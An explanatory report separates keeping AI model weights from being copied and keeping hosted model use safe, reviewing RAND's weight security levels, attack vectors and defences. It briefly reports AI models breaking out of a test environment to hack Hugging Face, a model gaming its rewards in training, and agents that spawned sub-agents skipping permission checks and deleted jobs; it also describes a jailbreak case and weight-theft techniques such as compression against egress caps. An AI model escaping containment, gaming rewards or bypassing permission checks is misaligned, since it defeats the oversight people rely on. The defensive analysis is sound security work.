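# Keeping AI model weights from being copied and keeping model use safe: two separate security objectives

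## Model weights, access, and the two things that can go wrong

An AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. The company that trained the model usually keeps this file on its own servers and sells access to the model's answers. Someone can still get a copy of the file, or use the model to do harm without copying it. These two problems need different defences, and a developer can solve one while failing badly at the other.

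### What weights are

Current AI models are neural networks, which are programs that pass their input through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes how the first layer processes the user's text with its group of weights, the next layer processes the result with its own, and so on until an answer comes out. Training begins with naive, often random weights. The developer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how well it does, and adjusts the weights, so the final weights contain whatever the model has learned.

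Building the same model from scratch would require its architecture (the layout of the layers and connections), the training data, the training methods and a great deal of computing power. The weights are the product of all this, so a thief who copies them gets the result without paying to develop it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

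Model weights are at least a well-defined thing to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with know-how. A company can keep weights on a set of secured servers, but it cannot do that with a training technique, which exists in code, in chat messages and in the heads of the people who thought of it, and can leak in conversation. The weights of a frontier model (one that matches or beats the best of its time) also take up terabytes, and RAND expects that size to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent.

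### How a hosted model is served

Most people who use a frontier model never have access to its weights. They type into a chat window, or their software sends a request through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. The model processes the request on servers that the developer controls, a step called inference, and the server returns only the output, such as text, an image, or code.

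Other software sits between the customer and the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the *model* from the *system* built around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat interface, web access and content processing. The surrounding software is important for safety because the developer can use it to filter out harmful requests and answers. The developer can also keep records and close accounts. These safeguards work because every request has to pass through the developer's machines.

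The model behind an AI agent, which carries out tasks instead of only answering, most likely still runs at the provider. It can seem to have moved because a coding agent, for example, reads and edits files on the customer's own laptop. Rescorla explains that a wrapper program sends the user's request to the model along with a list of available tools. The model replies with a structured message naming the tool to run, and the wrapper runs it, may well do so on the laptop, and returns the result. This loop repeats until the model has enough information for a final answer.

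Bengio and colleagues order levels of model access from closed to open. At the most closed level, outsiders cannot interact with the model at all. At the next levels, people can use the model only through a particular application, then through an API, and then through an API that also lets customers fine-tune it, meaning train it a little further on their own examples. The developer keeps the weights file at all of these levels. At the most open level, anyone can download it.

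### What someone needs in order to run a copy

According to RAND, to run a model, someone who has its weights needs only computing power for inference and the architecture. Keeping the architecture secret offers little protection, because it is a small piece of information that many employees have to know, an engineer can memorise it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

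Computing power is more of an obstacle, though how much more depends on the thief. RAND cites a 2024 estimate that puts the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process (a thousand tokens make about 750 words). That figure does not show how much hardware is needed to start. Just holding one terabyte of weights would take the memory of thirteen Nvidia H100s, common data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, so a home computer would not be enough. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information policy agency, notes that people can run downloaded weights on their own machines or on computing power bought from a cloud service, and that users of large models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres.

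Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and fine-tuning the largest openly downloadable models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the danger of malicious use is concentrated among well-resourced actors. The same reasoning should also apply to stolen weights. These requirements reduce the number of thieves who could do much with a copy, but they don't reduce the danger from the best-resourced thieves, who have their own data centres.

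### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security traditionally has three aims. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read something, integrity means that nobody has tampered with it, and availability means that it works when people need it. All three apply to model weights. A spy who copies the file breaks its confidentiality. A saboteur who alters it so that the model writes subtly faulty code breaks its integrity, and one who knocks the servers offline breaks its availability. RAND's report covers only the first of these risks, theft of the weights.

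Harmful use doesn't fit well into the three traditional security categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability. If a customer gets a hosted model to help with a cyberattack, the weights are still secret and unchanged, and the service is still running normally.

The US standards institute NIST separates misuse from integrity violations, although in both cases the model produces something its owner did not want. NIST (2025) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and a NIST presentation on the subject lists four goals an attacker may have: availability breakdown, integrity violation, privacy compromise and misuse. An integrity violation makes the model give *incorrect* output. Misuse means deliberately getting around the restrictions that the owner of a generative AI system has placed on its use. The distinction is a good one because a misused model's output may be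 entirely correct, as when it gives someone working instructions for a weapon. NIST's list puts learning a model's parameters under privacy compromise, so theft and misuse are in separate categories there as well.

### The two objectives

**Weight confidentiality** is the objective of preventing anyone from obtaining a copy of the weights without the developer's permission. **Safe use** is the objective of preventing anyone from causing serious harm with a model running under the developer's control.

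Weight confidentiality concerns who can obtain the weights, whatever they intend to do with them. Protection can be weaker or stronger, but the outcome is nearly binary, because an unauthorised copy either exists or does not. If one does, the developer cannot get it back, since its holder can easily make more copies. Deliberately released models have the same problem. Hosting sites can take them down, as Bengio and colleagues note, and this stops many casual users, but motivated people can still find copies that others have saved or posted elsewhere.

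Losses of this kind have already happened on a small scale. RAND counts one irreversible leak of a model that was then among the most capable, and possibly a second, citing news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. These findings are compatible if leaks are counted separately from thefts, though both breach weight confidentiality. Thefts may also have gone undetected, because copying a file leaves the original in place and a competent spy would keep the theft secret.

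Safe use concerns requests and their consequences, so purpose and context come into it. A dispute over Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how awkward that can be. The US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Officials feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, meaning find inputs that get past the safeguards, as Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the technique in question amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Defenders do that every day. An attacker who wants a list of flaws to exploit could send the same request, word for word. (This is the company's description of its own product in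 the middle of a dispute, and the government's letter gave no specifics.)

Keeping model use safe is a matter of degree. Anthropic said that outside and internal testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. It also said that probably no provider can currently resist every jailbreak, and that someone would likely find a universal one eventually. It said it aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to catch the successful ones quickly. A developer could not accept occasional theft of the weights in the same way.

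A developer can also restore safe use after a failure. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer on the day the order arrived, since it could not otherwise be sure of complying. It then trained a better classifier, a separate model that screens for dangerous requests, to block the reported technique, and the models were back by 1 July. When the classifier stops a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to another model, Opus 4.8. For smaller problems, a developer can ban one account or tighten one filter. These measures can't undo an attack that someone has already carried out or erase instructions that a user has saved. They also don't work on a copy on somebody else's computer, and whoever holds that copy can remove the safeguards trained into it.

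The four invented cases below show how the objectives come apart.

| | Harmless use | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer still holds the only copy** | A pharmacist asks a hosted model to check a patient leaflet for spelling mistakes. | A paying customer gets a hosted model to write ransomware and locks a hospital's records with it. |
| **Someone has copied the weights** | An engineer takes the weights home without permission and uses the model to plan holidays. | A criminal gang steals the weights, runs them on rented servers and attacks a water company. |

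The ransomware case is a failure of safe use, though the weights stay confidential. The engineer's case is a serious breach of confidentiality even though every request is innocent, because the developer now has to worry about how well the engineer secures a home computer and who might buy or steal the weights from the engineer. The gang's attack is a harmful use, but it falls outside safe use as defined here because the developer no longer controls the model, and preventing the attack would have required preventing the theft.

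### Authorised to do what?

Whether a person had authorised access is not enough to tell the two problems apart. Authorised access is access the developer has granted, such as a customer account, an employee's tool or a contractor's platform. The ransomware customer had authorised access, but that did not permit them to use the model for any purpose they liked. A thief can also steal weights without sending the model a harmful request, or any request at all. A rival company could steal weights to avoid the cost of training and then run an otherwise legitimate business on them.

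People can also gain unauthorised access to a model's answers without touching the weights. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give its Mythos model to a limited number of companies for testing. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access the same day and kept using it. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) adds that they reportedly did not use it for cybersecurity purposes, and that the company was investigating a claim of access through an outside vendor's environment. Neither article describes dangerous use of the model or copying of the weights. Anthropic had lost control over who could use the model, which is a real security failure, but one it could still end by cutting off access.

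The distinction between authorised and unauthorised users matters to safe use because a developer can offer different people different safeguards. Bove describes Fable, which was for general use, as having the same underlying capabilities as Mythos but with more guardrails and filters. In late June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 selected US companies and federal agencies. An arrangement like that depends on the developer knowing who is using the model.

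### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. The developer has chosen to give up the first objective, weight confidentiality, so downloading the weights is not a breach. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a public model no longer has any value. Tse and colleagues call such releases one-directional, because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never undo the release. A developer can instead give the weights only to vetted researchers, an option NTIA describes. The weights can then stay confidential, but this also depends on the researchers' security.

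Publishing the weights also removes most of a developer's means of limiting harmful use. According to NTIA, the developer can no longer monitor or moderate how people use the model, or withdraw access. The developer must then rely largely on steps taken before release, such as testing for dangerous abilities and filtering dangerous material out of the training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because the risks cross borders irreversibly and the safeguards are relatively easy to remove.

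Developers still have good reasons to publish model weights. Researchers can study the model directly, hospitals and banks can run it without sending their data to anyone, and people can adapt it to languages that the big companies neglect. Bengio and colleagues think these benefits may outweigh the added risk for a model that is not capable enough to be dangerous. The decision gets harder as open-weight models improve, and in their report they put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

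### Harm without a thief or a misuser

A model can also cause serious harm by its own behaviour, even when nobody has stolen it or asked it to do anything wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). The target was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which had detected the attack and announced it days earlier (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*).

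## What the RAND report on securing model weights covers and leaves out

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) covers how developers can keep model weights confidential, but not how they can keep customers from using the models to do harm. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, grade only how well a developer protects its weights from theft.

### What is in scope

The RAND report focuses "exclusively on the risk from theft, copying, or mimicry of the weights" of frontier models. Mimicry means rebuilding a model's abilities from its answers, without access to the weights. RAND wrote the report with large language models and similar systems in mind, which customers expect to be able to use online at any time. That expectation limits how far a developer can isolate the copies that serve them.

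RAND then names several things that it considers important but does not cover:

- keeping other components secret, such as the architecture, the training data and the source code
- protecting the model's integrity and availability
- "guarding against the misuse of legitimate APIs"
- planning how to limit the harm once someone has stolen the model.

The RAND report sets aside misuse of legitimate APIs in half a sentence. Preventing such misuse, for example by a paying customer who gets a hosted model to write ransomware, is roughly the objective of safe use.

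RAND's eight urgent priorities for AI companies are all about stopping theft and don't cover what customers ask the model to do. They include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and hiring outside experts to attack the defences.

### Why RAND chose the weights

RAND gives two reasons for focusing on model weights, risk and feasibility. The risk is that a thief who steals a single file gets the costly product of training and can then run the model cheaply.

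Protecting the weights is feasible because hardly anyone who uses them needs to read them. A customer sends text and gets text back, so a developer can put the weights behind an interface that returns answers without exposing the file. The other components are harder to protect. Too many people know the architecture, and developers often scrape their training data from public websites or buy it from commercial suppliers, so other people already have much of it.

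These are reasons to start with weights, but they don't imply that misuse matters less. Sella Nevo, the lead author, described the choice the same way in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), saying the team had decided to "at least start there".

### The word "misuse" in the title

On its catalogue page, RAND describes *Securing AI Model Weights: Preventing Theft and Misuse of Frontier Models* as a study of protecting weights from theft, though the subtitle might lead a reader to expect equal coverage of misuse. RAND also says there that protecting frontier models from "theft and misuse" will become more important.

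The report's title makes sense if "misuse" means what a thief does with stolen weights. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the developer's monitoring and trained refusals no longer matter much once someone has the weights. He said his greatest concern was someone using a model to do something terrible, and that it would be no comfort if the company had a better model a few months later. Preventing theft prevents that kind of misuse, but it doesn't stop people who can do harm through an ordinary account.

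### How RAND built the levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, though the report's conclusion gives the number as 31. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations, and two specialists in insider threats. RAND also searched published sources for real attacks.

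It then sorted attackers into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level to match each.

| Attacker grade | Roughly comparable to | Time and budget for one operation | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited security expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person with their own tools | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
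| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an employee with sensitive access | Several months, up to $1 million for the outside team | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations of leading cyber powers | 100 people with varied skills and a state's resources | A year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the same powers | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

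RAND grades operations, not the organisations that run them. It estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and it reserves OC5 for the few operations those powers care about most.

RAND puts insiders in the same grade as crime syndicates because it thinks that resisting either takes a similar investment. Nevo used some arithmetic to explain to Rodriguez and Harris why insiders rank so high. If 50 employees can read the weights, and the company is 98 per cent sure that each one won't leak them, the chance that nobody does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent. The chance of a leak is therefore about 64 per cent.

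RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting unpatched software, stealing passwords, and undermining or bypassing access controls. Others involve wiretaps, break-ins, compromised suppliers, or bribery and extortion. One category covers attacks specific to AI, including distillation and model extraction. RAND generally required evidence that a vector had worked in the real world. It also accepted vectors that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few that several experts vouched for without public proof.

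The experts then judged how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed at each attack against an average technology company with only basic protection. They used a scale from 1 (a chance of up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). RAND calls the results a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion because many experts gave comments or ranges instead of numbers.

The scores largely decided where each defence went. A defence against a given attack belongs in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that attack. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Defences against bribed employees should therefore begin at SL3, where RAND's insider-threat programme first appears. Further rounds of consultation led to adjustments, such as adding backup layers in case one defence failed.

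The scores cover single steps towards the weights, not whole thefts. An attack with a score of 1 can still succeed. If one operation has a 5 per cent chance of success and ten independent groups try it, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 per cent. RAND itself points out that many attempts raise the overall chance of success.

The RAND report leaves out training data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data to change the model's behaviour. It also leaves out most prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads so that the model follows the attacker instead of its operator. The report covers prompt injection only when it relates to code execution, because making a server run the attacker's program could help the attacker reach the weights. Making the model insult a customer or give out dangerous instructions does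 not.

### A level and its benchmark

Each security level is defined by which attackers the system should stop. It also has a benchmark, a list of the measures that RAND estimates to be the minimum for stopping them, including all the measures from the levels below.

RAND says that systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the matching attackers, and that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its matching attackers. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

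### Measures that look like misuse controls

Several measures in the benchmarks closely resemble safeguards against harmful use. RAND puts most of them under "AI model resilience" and warns that it considers them less reliable than most of its other measures. To see how much they would help with safe use, suppose a paying customer asks once, with no trick in the wording, for a program that encrypts every file on a company's network and deletes the backups. The answer is a few pages of code.

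**Adversarial training (SL2).** The developer generates examples of known techniques for making a model misbehave and adds them to the training data so that the model learns to resist them. The RAND report describes this measure in one sentence and doesn't explain its purpose, but its list of attacks suggests one. An attacker once got MathGPT, an application that turned users' questions into Python code, to produce code that exposed the application's internal settings. Training against such tricks and against jailbreaks should make both work less often. The ransomware request uses no trick, so the model will refuse it only if the developer has trained it to refuse such requests, which the SL2 benchmark doesn't require.

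At SL3, the RAND report recommends **blocking potentially malicious queries**. The developer should run automated and manual monitoring for jailbreaks, "queries about dangerous content", attempts to break into the system, and signs of distillation or extraction. It should block what it finds and suspend accounts in severe cases. This measure could stop the customer's ransomware request directly if the filter treats malware as dangerous content.

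RAND does not define dangerous content, however, or say how many harmful queries the filter may miss or how anyone should test it. Much of the remaining detail is about volume of use. RAND recommends that the developer add up each user's activity over many small sessions, and watch all users together in case an attacker spreads the work over fake accounts. A single request from one customer would not show up in either count. RAND also asks for a separate component that detects and blocks adversarial inputs, which could help against jailbreaks but might miss a plainly worded request for dangerous content.

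**Query limits per credential (SL3).** RAND explicitly presents this limit as a way to protect the weights. It estimates that at 100 tokens per second, an attacker would likely need months to extract all of them. The same limit allows a customer to generate 8.6 million tokens a day, or about 6.5 million words. At that rate, the model could produce the ransomware program, at perhaps 3,000 tokens, in half a minute.

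**Adversarial output detection (SL4).** A separate component, possibly another AI model, looks for answers that seem to result from malicious activity and blocks them before they reach the user or another program. This could stop the ransomware code if the developer built the detector to recognise malware. RAND doesn't say that it should, and a detector that looks only for signs of an attack on the developer's own servers would seem to fit the description too. A developer at SL3 would not need a detector.

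At SL5, RAND mentions "abuse of legitimate APIs", which seems to contradict the scope chapter but must mainly mean using the API to get at the weights. RAND recommends keeping the weights in special tamper-proof hardware, admits that this does not protect against such abuse, and says that the sections on permitted interfaces and model resilience deal with it. At SL5 those sections contain two new measures, neither of which would affect a harmful request. One restricts outside connections to the isolated network. The other makes every computation take the same time whatever the weights are, so that nobody can infer the weights from delays.

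### A developer says "we meet SL3"

Suppose that a hospital group is choosing an AI supplier and a developer tells it, "we meet SL3". The developer might mean the outcome or the benchmark. If it means the outcome, and the claim is true, two things follow:

- A team of ten experienced criminals with a million dollars and several months would likely fail to copy the weights.
- A disgruntled senior researcher would likely fail too.

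If the developer means that it has implemented the whole benchmark, the hospital can also infer that skilled outsiders have tested the system by attacking it with employee credentials, and that some kind of filter screens queries for jailbreaks and dangerous content. The hospital can't infer either from the outcome alone, because RAND expects companies to adapt the lists, so a developer might protect its weights in another way and have no such filter.

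Much that the hospital might care about does not follow in either case:

- *The weights are safe from foreign intelligence services.* Stopping their standard operations is the aim of SL4.
- *Users can't get dangerous help from the model.* RAND tells the SL3 attack team to pay special attention to the interface to the weights and its login system. Nobody has to measure how often harmful requests succeed.
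- *The developer knows who its customers are.* The benchmark includes background checks on employees but no identity checks on customers.
- *Nobody has tampered with the model.* SL3 includes regular comparison of security software with a trusted copy. RAND says that a developer could extend this to protect integrity more broadly, but that integrity is not its focus.
- *Patient records in the hospital's prompts will stay private.* RAND's scope is the weights, not customers' data.
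- *An official body has certified the developer.* The benchmark does require outside reviews, but RAND did not create a certificate.

The reverse inference fails as well. A developer that only meets SL2 could have excellent safeguards against harmful use.

The hospital should ask which copies of the model the claim covers. RAND considered five settings: training, research, internal use, the public API, and installation at another organisation. An extra, poorly guarded copy in any of them can defeat good security everywhere else. The date of RAND's scores also matters, because they describe what attackers could do in 2024, and RAND warned that some could change substantially. Grades based on attackers' headcount and budget also go out of date as software does more of the hackers' work, because a million dollars then buys a stronger attack.

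### Are the levels a grade for overall security?

One complaint about the levels is that readers take them as a rating of a company's overall security, when they cover only theft of the weights. This is an easy mistake to make when a definition is quoted on its own, such as in a slide deck. RAND defines SL3 as "a system that can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats", which doesn't mention weights.

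The law firm Hogan Lovells slightly overstates the RAND report's scope in *Picking AI's Brain*. It describes the report's 38 attack vectors as ways to get at both a model's weights and its training data, but the report excludes the secrecy of training data.

RAND says that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and that they should inform security teams' decisions, not replace them. This disclaimer makes clear that the lists are not a certificate, and it warns that they may be incomplete or need adapting, even for weight theft. But it doesn't warn that harmful use is a different subject, which a reader learns only from the scope chapter.

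RAND also wanted the levels to give companies and policymakers a shared language, and designed them to fit the companies' own safety policies. When people use short labels this way, they tend to drop the caveats. The misreading is the reader's mistake, but RAND could have made it less likely by choosing a better name.

In their 2026 report on protecting know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the original grades *weight* security levels, WSL1 to WSL5, which makes a claim like "We meet WSL3" much harder to misunderstand.

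### The 2026 report adds other secrets, not misuse

The new name was needed because the 2026 report adds a second scale, the insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. The report covers the theft, leakage or unauthorised replication of these insights, and considers integrity and availability only where they affect secrecy. RAND has widened its scope to include other secrets, but not misuse.

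Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while a stolen training method gives the thief nothing to run yet but can be used in every later model, given enough computing power, data and skilled staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is nearly a threefold gain each year.

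The method is much the same as in 2024. Twenty experts took part, and the list grew to 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six are specific to insights, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing a researcher out in conversation, and learning secrets from former employees. Another of the six, which RAND left out in 2024, is poisoning the training data so that the finished model leaks insights when triggered. RAND lists poisoning because it can leak secrets, not because a poisoned model might give harmful answers.

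A developer can aim for different levels on the two scales, for instance WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights. The levels are not fully independent, because weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them. The report therefore recommends suitable weight security first, then further measures. At ISL5 these include a ban on remote work on the protected insights, travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to decide which insights justify such measures.

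One reason given for secrecy is harmful use, since some insights could help people without expertise develop dangerous capabilities. But the new measures for "AI model resilience" at ISL2 only protect know-how, and would not make a model refuse to write ransomware. Developers should keep access keys out of software that customers can inspect, control the use of insights as training data, and limit what their interfaces reveal.

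## How to keep model weights from being copied

RAND's benchmarks list dozens of measures for each security level, and no developer can put them all in place at once. RAND generally advises getting one level's controls working well before paying for the next level's. The exception is slow work, such as redesigning a data centre, which a developer in a hurry has to start early. The steps below are roughly ordered so that later ones depend on earlier ones. For example, a company can't limit who reads the weights until it knows where all the copies are. Extra effort on one step doesn't make up for skipping another, since even the best defence against software flaws doesn't prevent bribery.

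### Choose the attacker to stop

How much more a developer needs to do depends on which attackers it wants to stop. Eight of RAND's 38 attack vectors are probably infeasible for amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for the leading cyber powers. A developer that plans only for criminals can leave out the defences against those eight.

Choosing which attacker to defend against takes little effort, but it is easy to choose one that is too weak. People often estimate what an attack would cost and who could afford it, but RAND warns that this is misleading when the attacker is a state. A new flaw in the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but an intelligence service that already has one can use it again for very little.

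The choice of which attacker to plan for also goes out of date as models improve. In early April 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A developer that doesn't revisit the choice may get no warning that it planned for too weak an attacker, because a stronger one is probably also better at hiding.

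### Find every copy

A developer has many more copies of a model than the ones that serve customers. Training software regularly saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights, so that engineers can go back to one if something goes wrong. Anthropic went back to one in February 2026, discarding three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. A late checkpoint may be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. The developer may also have backups, fine-tuned versions, smaller versions that run faster, and copies researchers have saved for experiments.

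Other companies may hold copies too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 as available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as well as from Anthropic directly, so its weights are presumably in several companies' data centres. A blog post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that supply its computing power. (The RSP is Anthropic's safety policy.) This seems right for ordinary servers, because whoever runs a machine can usually read its memory.

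An inventory of every copy of the weights helps prevent one of the simplest thefts, taking a forgotten copy instead of a well-guarded one. Under RAND's SL2 benchmark, developers store weights only on servers and monitor copies across their network. The main drawback is inconvenience, since researchers can't keep a copy on a workstation and engineers can't go back to an old checkpoint once they delete it. The inventory has failed if a weights-sized file turns up somewhere that isn't on the list, so someone has to keep searching for such files after the first inventory.

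### Reduce the number of people and programs with access

RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should be able to read the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number is very small, such as in the low tens. Others called cutting it that far unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

Giving fewer people access to the weights makes a leak less likely. Under the assumptions of Nevo's example, which include 98 per cent reliability for each person, cutting the number of people with access from 50 to 20 lowers the chance of a leak from 64 per cent to 33 per cent, and cutting it to ten lowers it to 18 per cent. But the 98 per cent figure is only an illustration, and ten people is very few for a company that has to train, serve and study a model around the clock. RAND thinks better interfaces can ease much of this conflict between restricting access and getting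 work done, because they let people work with a model without being able to read its weights.

Programs' access also needs to be limited, because a thief who takes over a program can read whatever the program can. Anthropic says it has reduced the number of both human and automated accounts with *standing* (always-on) access to systems that hold weights or customer data. The alternative is access that someone requests for a particular task and that expires afterward, which is safer but slows people down.

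AI agents make it harder to know which programs have access, because one agent can start others. A security blog's summary of Anthropic's second risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped the usual permission checks. The company found out about them when one deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that it says would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

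Nothing suggests that these agents copied any weights, but a developer should find out what can reach its most sensitive machines before an accident reveals it. It can regularly compare the permissions it has granted with the access logs, then remove unused permissions and investigate any unexplained access.

### Replace raw access with narrow interfaces

Customers already use models without being able to read the weights, and most employees can work in a similar way. Through a narrow interface, a researcher sends a request to a service, which runs the model and returns its answer or measurements of its internal activity.

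From SL3 upwards, RAND wants everyone who works with the weights to go through software that makes copying harder. That software should offer only simple kinds of access and contain as little outside code as possible, to shrink the attack surface (the points where an attacker could try to get in). RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability" and that finding a particular bug in it is a detail.

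A narrow interface limits what a thief can do with a stolen employee account. It is most inconvenient for researchers who study a model's internals, since each new kind of experiment may need a new interface function that someone has to write and review. If that takes weeks, people will ask for exceptions. A growing list of exceptions is a sign that the interface is failing, even if nobody has abused one yet.

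### Require two people to approve access

Some jobs require the raw weights, such as moving them to a new data centre. For these, a developer can require a second person to approve each request, so that one bribed engineer or one stolen password is not enough to copy the weights.

Requiring a second person's approval delays work, and somebody has to be available to approve urgent repairs at night. The protection depends on the second person checking each request. Approvals that arrive within seconds, or an approver who has never refused anything, suggest that the second person is approving requests without checking them. An intruder who controls the system that records approvals could bypass both people, so that system needs as much protection as the weights.

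### Limit how fast data can leave

Egress is data leaving a system, and an egress limit caps how much can leave in a given time. A list of stolen passwords might be a few megabytes and could leave under almost any cap. A 2-terabyte model is 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, and the time it takes to copy is that number divided by the connection speed in bits per second.

| Speed of the connection | Size of the file | Time to copy it |
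|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 terabytes | 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 2 terabytes | 16 million seconds, or about 185 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 125 gigabytes (compressed sixteenfold) | 1 million seconds, or about 12 days |

An egress limit slows a theft rather than blocking it, which gives the security team time to notice. If the team has a 1 per cent chance of noticing on any given day, it has an 84 per cent chance of catching a thief who needs 185 days to copy the weights. The chance falls to 11 per cent for a thief who needs 12 days, and close to zero for one who needs an afternoon.

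The compressed case is realistic. In tests on small models, Brown, Rivera and colleagues found that a thief could compress weights at least sixteenfold with little loss of ability (*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, 2026). This could shorten a theft from months to days, so a developer should set its limit based on the compressed size. In the example, the limit would have to fall to about 62 kilobits per second for the theft to take 185 days again.

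That is slow enough to cause problems for a public service. A model that writes 100 tokens per second produces about 75 words, or roughly 450 bytes of text, each second. A 1-megabit-per-second connection can carry fewer than 300 such answers at once, and a 62-kilobit-per-second connection can carry 17. If 100,000 customers are getting answers at once, the service needs about 360 megabits per second for the text alone. A thief who could use all of that capacity could copy the uncompressed 2 terabytes in about 12 hours.

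These numbers may explain why egress limits led to what RAND calls a "heated debate" among its experts. Some thought the limits were incredibly useful and could be imposed without much effect on legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. Both sides could be right about different machines. A research cluster has little reason to send terabytes out, so a low cap there should interfere little with legitimate use. Servers that answer the public have to send a lot of data, so it may work better to cap each machine separately and compare the data it sends with the answers its customers asked for.

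At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the cap, because an intruder who has taken over a server might be able to change a software setting. Anthropic says it has also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Engineers then have to list every outside connection their work depends on, and some things will break until they do. The signs of trouble are traffic that doesn't match customer activity and a small, steady flow of data to an unfamiliar destination.

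Brown and colleagues consider three further defences: making the weights harder to compress, making them harder for an intruder to find, and adding a forensic watermark, a hidden mark that identifies copies of the weights. They recommend the watermark most strongly because it is cheap and reasonably robust. However, it can't prevent copying, and it helps only once the developer has found a copy to examine.

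### Encrypt the weights while the model is running

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a server normally has to decrypt them before it can run the model. Anyone who fully controls the server can then read them from its memory.

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by using processors with a protected area that even the machine's administrators can't read. The developer's key system checks a signed report from the processor and releases the decryption key only if the report shows that an approved program is running. If done properly, this would also address much of the concern about cloud providers, because their staff couldn't read the protected data on the machines they run.

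RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right strategic next step for weight security. They considered it feasible in the near term, but RAND described the technology as still at an early stage and not ready for production as of mid-2024. The SL4 benchmark therefore includes it only "when available". It also requires suitable hardware and makes faults harder to investigate, because engineers can't look inside the machine.

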